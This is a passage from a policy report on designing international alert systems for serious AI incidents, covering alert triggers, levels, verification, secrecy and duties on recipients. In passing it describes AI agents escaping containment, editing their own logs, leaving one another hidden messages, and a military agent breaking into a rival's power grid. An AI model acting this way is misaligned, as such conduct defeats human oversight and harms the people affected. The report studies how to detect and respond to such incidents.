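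| UN risk management framework | Talks proposed in November 2026 | Common standards and transparency rules |

The developers' channel connects Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving their tests or defences. Governments don't take part, though the Forum is exploring ways to share information with them.

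Axios reported that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, along with a channel for AI incidents, after a summit in September 2026. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so even a simple phone line between them could carry the most important warnings. However, it would not help other countries, and it would work only if both sides answered. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart.

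The network of safety institutes links government bodies that test AI models. Its ten founding members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. They have run joint tests, so a technical warning from one institute would reach people able to understand it. But membership doesn't oblige an institute to send one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving the institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis, with trigger conditions that governments agree in advance.

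The UN's main advantage is its reach. Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July was the first discussion of AI for 111 of the countries there, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). At a summit in Barbados in November, he called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wants governments to develop it within a year and argues that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

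Canada's proposal began with a meeting of G7 leaders and AI executives in June 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum where countries could agree on standards, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board (Hemmadi, 2026). The G20 countries created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor risks to the global financial system. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts and said it would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he was still urging governments to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

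Testing before release would not have caught the unreleased prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Twice a year, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund confidentially brief finance ministers and central bankers on unlikely but severe risks. A technology board could usefully give similar briefings on AI, but it would need a separate, much faster procedure for a model that has already escaped.

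Singapore's proposal is closer to an alert system. On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries agree on categories of incident and what to share about each, then run a pilot to exchange reports securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted the pilot to cover near misses that existing rules leave out. On 9 November governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. The pilot could provide the procedure needed to carry out this pledge.

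Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body might agree on definitions faster than governments could, but few people would trust it to issue an alert about one of its founders.

### Who may raise an alert

Governments have a strong claim to raise alerts because they can back them with intelligence and police powers. But a government may hesitate to embarrass its own industry, and most governments know little about what happens inside frontier developers. Developers see the evidence first but have the most to lose by sharing it. Outside experts have less to lose, but they may have no right to see a developer's records, as with the EU's scientific panel. A developer's staff can reveal what their managers would rather hide,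 though an engineer who has seen only one team's logs may misjudge the danger.

Victims and users should also be on the list. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but businesses and governments also encounter failures when they use the models.

A system can accept reports from all these people but let only one office turn them into alerts. That office can compare a developer's account with a victim's, and recipients don't have to judge whether a stranger's warning is genuine. However, one powerful government might block alerts at that office. Letting any three member governments send an alert over the office's objection would reduce that risk.

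Staff need a way to reach the office without going through their managers. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* recommends protected channels outside the normal management hierarchy, and laws that void any non-disclosure agreement that stops staff from telling the authorities about a hazard. It summarises a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries at the December 2025 Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law.

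### What should trigger an alert

A fixed list of events is the fastest trigger for an alert. An engineer can check at any hour whether someone has copied a model's weights, and the company can't delay the alert by arguing about how serious the theft is. But a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and few people writing one in 2024 would have included AI agents leaving one another messages on a German wiki.

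A scoring rule, like the four questions in the International Health Regulations, can cover an event that nobody foresaw. It also makes decisions more consistent, since two officials who give the same answers must reach the same result. But early answers are often guesses, and a company that wants to avoid an alert can skew them.

Expert judgement handles unfamiliar events best. Experts can recognise when an apparently minor event, such as an agent editing its own logs, should change beliefs about a whole class of models. But they are slower and less predictable, and may disagree when a decision is most urgent, as WHO's committee did in January 2020.

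These methods work better together. A short list could cover events that always require a notice, a few questions could sort most of the rest, and a small group of experts could add cases that the questions miss. The Frontier Model Forum argues that reporting duties should have concrete thresholds, because companies will interpret vague thresholds differently and too many reports will hide the important ones. It would let companies share near misses voluntarily. Experts at the Athens Roundtable gave notable support to a similar split, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for early warning signs. Voluntary reports are probably more candid, but developers can leave out their most embarrassing near misses.

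### How many false alarms are worth one catch

Suppose an alert office receives 1,000 reports in a year, and 10 of them concern grave risks. These figures and the costs that follow are invented. The office can choose between a sensitive rule and a strict one.

| | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grave risks caught | 9 | 5 |
| Grave risks missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 99 | 5 |
| Alerts that are right | 9 of 108, or 1 in 12 | 5 of 10, or 1 in 2 |

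The strict rule looks more reliable to anyone who receives its alerts, but it misses half the grave risks. Let M be the average cost of a miss and F the average cost of a false alarm. The total cost of errors is then:

Sensitive rule: M + 99F

Strict rule: 5M + 5F

Moving from the strict rule to the sensitive one adds 98 alerts, of which only 4, or about 1 in 25, are right. The "1 in 12" figure therefore makes the sensitive rule look better than it should in this comparison. The sensitive rule does less harm overall if 4M is greater than 94F, which means a miss must do more than 23.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

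If a miss costs €10 million and a false alarm costs €100,000 in staff time, errors cost €19.9 million under the sensitive rule and €50.5 million under the strict rule. But if the office publishes every alert, and each false one costs a developer €2 million in lost business, errors cost €208 million under the sensitive rule and €60 million under the strict rule. The best threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alert, and an office that begins with a confidential question can use a more sensitive rule than one that publishes every alert.

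For a risk that could kill thousands of people, a miss would do far more than 23.5 times as much harm as losing a few days of staff time. That favours the sensitive rule for grave risks as long as recipients keep responding, but they may stop after enough false alarms. If recipients always act on the strict rule's alerts but act on fewer than five-ninths of the sensitive rule's, the sensitive rule will prevent fewer disasters.

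### One level of alert or several

A single alert level is simple, and nobody can weaken a warning by choosing a lower level. But when the only alert available is a very serious one, officials tend to delay issuing it, as WHO did over Ebola in 2014.

Having several levels lets the office combine the two rules in the example. It could apply the sensitive rule first and then check the 108 reports that rule flags. If the check kept 8 of the 9 grave risks and cleared 90 of the 99 false alarms, the office would send 17 alerts, nearly half of them correct. It would catch 8 grave risks, compared with 5 under the strict rule.

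If each check took as much work as METR's visit to OpenAI, where three people spent six days each, 108 checks would take 1,944 person-days, or about nine people working for a year. Most checks would be quicker, but specialists who can do them are scarce.

Levels are useful only if recipients do something different at each. The United States introduced a five-colour scale for terrorist threats in 2002 and abandoned it in 2011. The national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours, and many people had no idea what to do when it changed from yellow to orange. An AI scale could avoid this by attaching a task to each level:

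| Level | Condition | What recipients do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A credible report that nobody has checked | Search their own records for similar events |
| Alert | Evidence supports the report | Take the precautions listed in the alert |
| Emergency | One country can't contain the danger | Coordinate shutdowns, blocks or searches |

### Who checks, and with what access

The developer's home government can usually get the best evidence, but may want to protect the company. An international team would be more independent, but would need access that the leading powers are unlikely to grant. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements.

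Technology doesn't yet offer a way around this. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run AI models. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself and wanted to deceive the inspectors.

An alert is easier to verify than compliance with an arms treaty. Inspectors enforcing a ban on dangerous training would need to establish that a country isn't doing it anywhere, while a team checking an alert only needs to establish whether a particular event happened. A developer could show outside testers the logs of the event and let them query the model on the developer's servers, without handing over the weights. The United States and China could begin with this kind of access, and each could refuse a request without leaving the system. These checks would reveal little about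 unreported events.

Designers must also decide whether to verify a concern before issuing an alert. Food authorities often warn the public before they finish testing, because a shop can take chicken off its shelves at little cost. Warning early also makes sense for an AI notice that asks recipients to search their logs, but it would be reckless if the alert would lead a hospital to switch off a model it depends on.

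### Who is told, and what stays secret

Alerting every country is fairer and gives each a chance to protect itself. Most countries use frontier models that they can't inspect, and Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, warned that policymakers may have limited visibility of how these systems work when something goes wrong. Alerting only a few governments makes a leak less likely. If, for illustration, each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking an alert, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 85% with 190. Real leaks are not independent, but secrecy still gets harder as the number of recipients grows.

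A leak matters most when the warning contains dangerous information. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes several leading models explain how to produce a nerve agent. A full description would help every developer fix the fault, but it would also let anyone else exploit it. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. That works because a fix makes the old method useless. But if people have already downloaded a vulnerable model, nobody can repair every copy, so the details may have to stay secret permanently.

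Most recipients of an alert don't need instructions for reproducing the problem. A hospital needs to know which product to stop using, while a rival developer needs the instructions to test its own model. The office issuing the alert could write a short version for wide circulation and a technical version for those who can fix the problem. Cybersecurity teams already label messages to show how widely recipients may share them, from named individuals only to the general public, and AI offices could use the same labels.

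Short versions can also be too vague to use. A network manager can't act on a warning that "an advanced model has behaved unexpectedly". Each alert should contain at least one step the recipient can take, such as blocking an address, replacing a password or turning off a feature. If the office can't find a step that is safe to disclose, it has probably chosen the wrong recipients.

### Must recipients act?

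A duty to act on warnings would prevent governments from ignoring them, but few would accept it because they can't know in advance what another country will ask them to do. Without that duty, governments could join easily but could also ignore warnings. A compromise is to require recipients to act or explain why they haven't.

In finance, the EU's European Systemic Risk Board can issue either a warning or a recommendation that obliges the recipient to act or justify inaction. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later it decided that six of them hadn't done enough and sent them recommendations. Housing policy is slow and politically painful, so the case isn't closely comparable to an escaped AI agent. Still, it suggests that a known problem can persist for years when a warning carries no duty to reply.

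The deadline for a reply could depend on the level of the warning. A government might have three days to answer an alert and one day to answer an emergency notice. The office could keep the replies confidential at first and publish them once the danger had passed.

Some governments couldn't act on an alert. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a frontier model in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying the model, allAfrica reported. Such a switch would let small countries respond to an alert by cutting off a faulty service they had bought, but it wouldn't protect them from an agent attacking from a server abroad.

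### Protecting countries that report

A country that reports an AI incident might see other governments block its companies' products, just as a country that reports a disease outbreak risks travel bans. Suppose Japan warns that agents built on a Japanese model have broken into foreign networks. Other governments might ban everything the developer sells, including products that run on a different and safer model, and the next country to have an incident would then be slower to report it.

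Member governments could promise to restrict only the model or feature named in an alert unless they had evidence against others. That would protect the company's other sales, though a government determined to help its own industry could still find some evidence. Developers could also pay into a fund that covers part of the loss when a good-faith report turns out to be wrong, much as the EU compensated vegetable growers after cucumbers were wrongly blamed for an E. coli outbreak in 2011. A generous fund might make people careless about what they report.

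The opposite method is to penalize developers that don't report. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris call, and argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of access to markets. If those principles included sharing warnings, a developer would have more to lose by hiding an incident than by reporting it. The effect depends on the size of the market, so France and its partners might persuade a large American developer, but Barbados alone could not.

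The developers' private channel needs separate protection. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling competitors about a concern can trigger a duty to report it to regulators. A narrow rule would protect the discussion but leave any duty to report the event itself unchanged. If everything that passed through the channel were exempt, a developer could mention a serious incident to its rivals and then argue that it had no duty to report it to governments.

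### Armed forces, rivals and the case for waiting

Military secrecy limits what any of these designs can achieve. No army will describe its most capable models to a rival, and the 1986 nuclear convention left notification of weapons accidents optional for similar reasons. But the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack, so in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

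If a military AI agent escaped from a test and got into a rival's power grid, its owner would urgently want to explain that nobody had ordered it. The rival might not believe this, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The owner could make its message more credible by including information the rival could use, such as the addresses the agent was using and the passwords it had stolen. The US–China channel would be most valuable for messages like these, which don't require either side to reveal how the agent works.

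Rivalry between countries also complicates non-military alerts. Reporting that a model has been stolen reveals weak security, and a government might raise a false alert to damage another country's leading company. Requiring evidence from two countries would make false alerts harder to raise, but it would also delay a true warning when only one country had the evidence.

The politics are also unpromising. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the UK could use its G20 presidency to pursue international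 guardrails, but needs the support of the US and China. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU is pursuing the subject through the G7, G20 and UN, and hopes that President Trump's losses in the midterm elections will help.

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may come only after a crisis, as it did after Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crash. They also found that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring, so it is still worth preparing beforehand. They recommend drafting agreements in advance.

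A more practical objection is that national systems should mature first. Few governments have reporting rules in force, officials have little experience of applying them, and an international system needs reports to pass on. An early agreement might also lock in poor definitions, which dozens of countries would have to renegotiate. These are good reasons not to fix detailed thresholds worldwide in 2027, but weak reasons to put off exchanging emergency phone numbers, agreeing on secure messaging and using the same case number in every country. None of these three measures depends on how a country defines an incident, and Australia could have used them all when OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox.

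Wong's pilot takes account of this objection, because a small group would test what works before anyone considered a wider framework. But the countries that volunteer may have few frontier developers. If the United States did not take part, participants would learn a lot about how to receive reports but much less about how to get people to submit them.

### Stolen weights in three countries

Suppose an American developer discovers that someone has copied its newest model's weights from a data centre it rents in Norway. A copy seems to be running on hired servers in Brazil, but nobody has used it to cause harm yet. Gomez and colleagues would escalate a case like this at once. This is how it might go under two contrasting designs.

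| Choice | Closed channel | Open network |
|---|---|---|
| Who may raise an alert | Governments | An international office, using reports from anyone |
| Trigger | Officials judge that serious harm is likely | A fixed list that includes stolen weights |
| Levels | One | Three |
| Who checks | The government that raises the alert | The office, with help from safety institutes |
| Who is told | Governments that the sender chooses | Contact points in every member country |
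| Duty on recipients | None | Act or explain within three days |
| Protection for those who report | Secrecy | Limits on using a report against its sender |

Under the closed channel, the company must first decide to tell the US government. California's law would not require a report to the state, because nobody has died or been injured, but the company might call federal officials on day 2 because of the White House's instruction to disclose incidents. Those officials suspect a foreign intelligence service. Some want to warn Norway and Brazil, while others fear revealing how they traced the copy, and nobody can show that serious harm is likely. The US warns Norway, a close ally, on day 9, and Brazil on day 16, when the agencies have agreed on a text. Most of the delay occurs after the US government has been told, and by day 16 the thieves have made more copies.

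The open network is faster. The company reports the theft on day 1, and because stolen weights are on the list, the office sends a notice on day 2 without debating the likely harm. Norwegian officials secure the data centre's records that afternoon. In Brazil, the contact point has the server's address but doesn't know whether the server holds the stolen model. One way to check is to ask the suspected copy questions that the original answers in a distinctive way. This is more reliable than comparing the files' digital fingerprints, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. The developer is willing to send the questions to Brazil, but not to every member country, because thieves who learned them could train the copy to answer differently.

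The test finishes on day 4 and suggests a match. The alert has reached the right people in time, but they cannot act on it. Brazilian officials want to switch the server off but have no evidence of a crime in Brazil that would satisfy a judge. They send the office an explanation, which fulfils their duty under the rules, and the copy keeps running.

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, to which the United States, Norway and Brazil all belong, solves part of the problem. It lets one country ask another to preserve computer data quickly, and requires each to keep a contact point open around the clock. Preserving the data would protect the evidence but wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. To do that, Brazilian officials would need a further power to disconnect a suspect server for a few days based on a foreign alert, and the hosting company would need a right to compensation if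 the server turned out not to hold the model.
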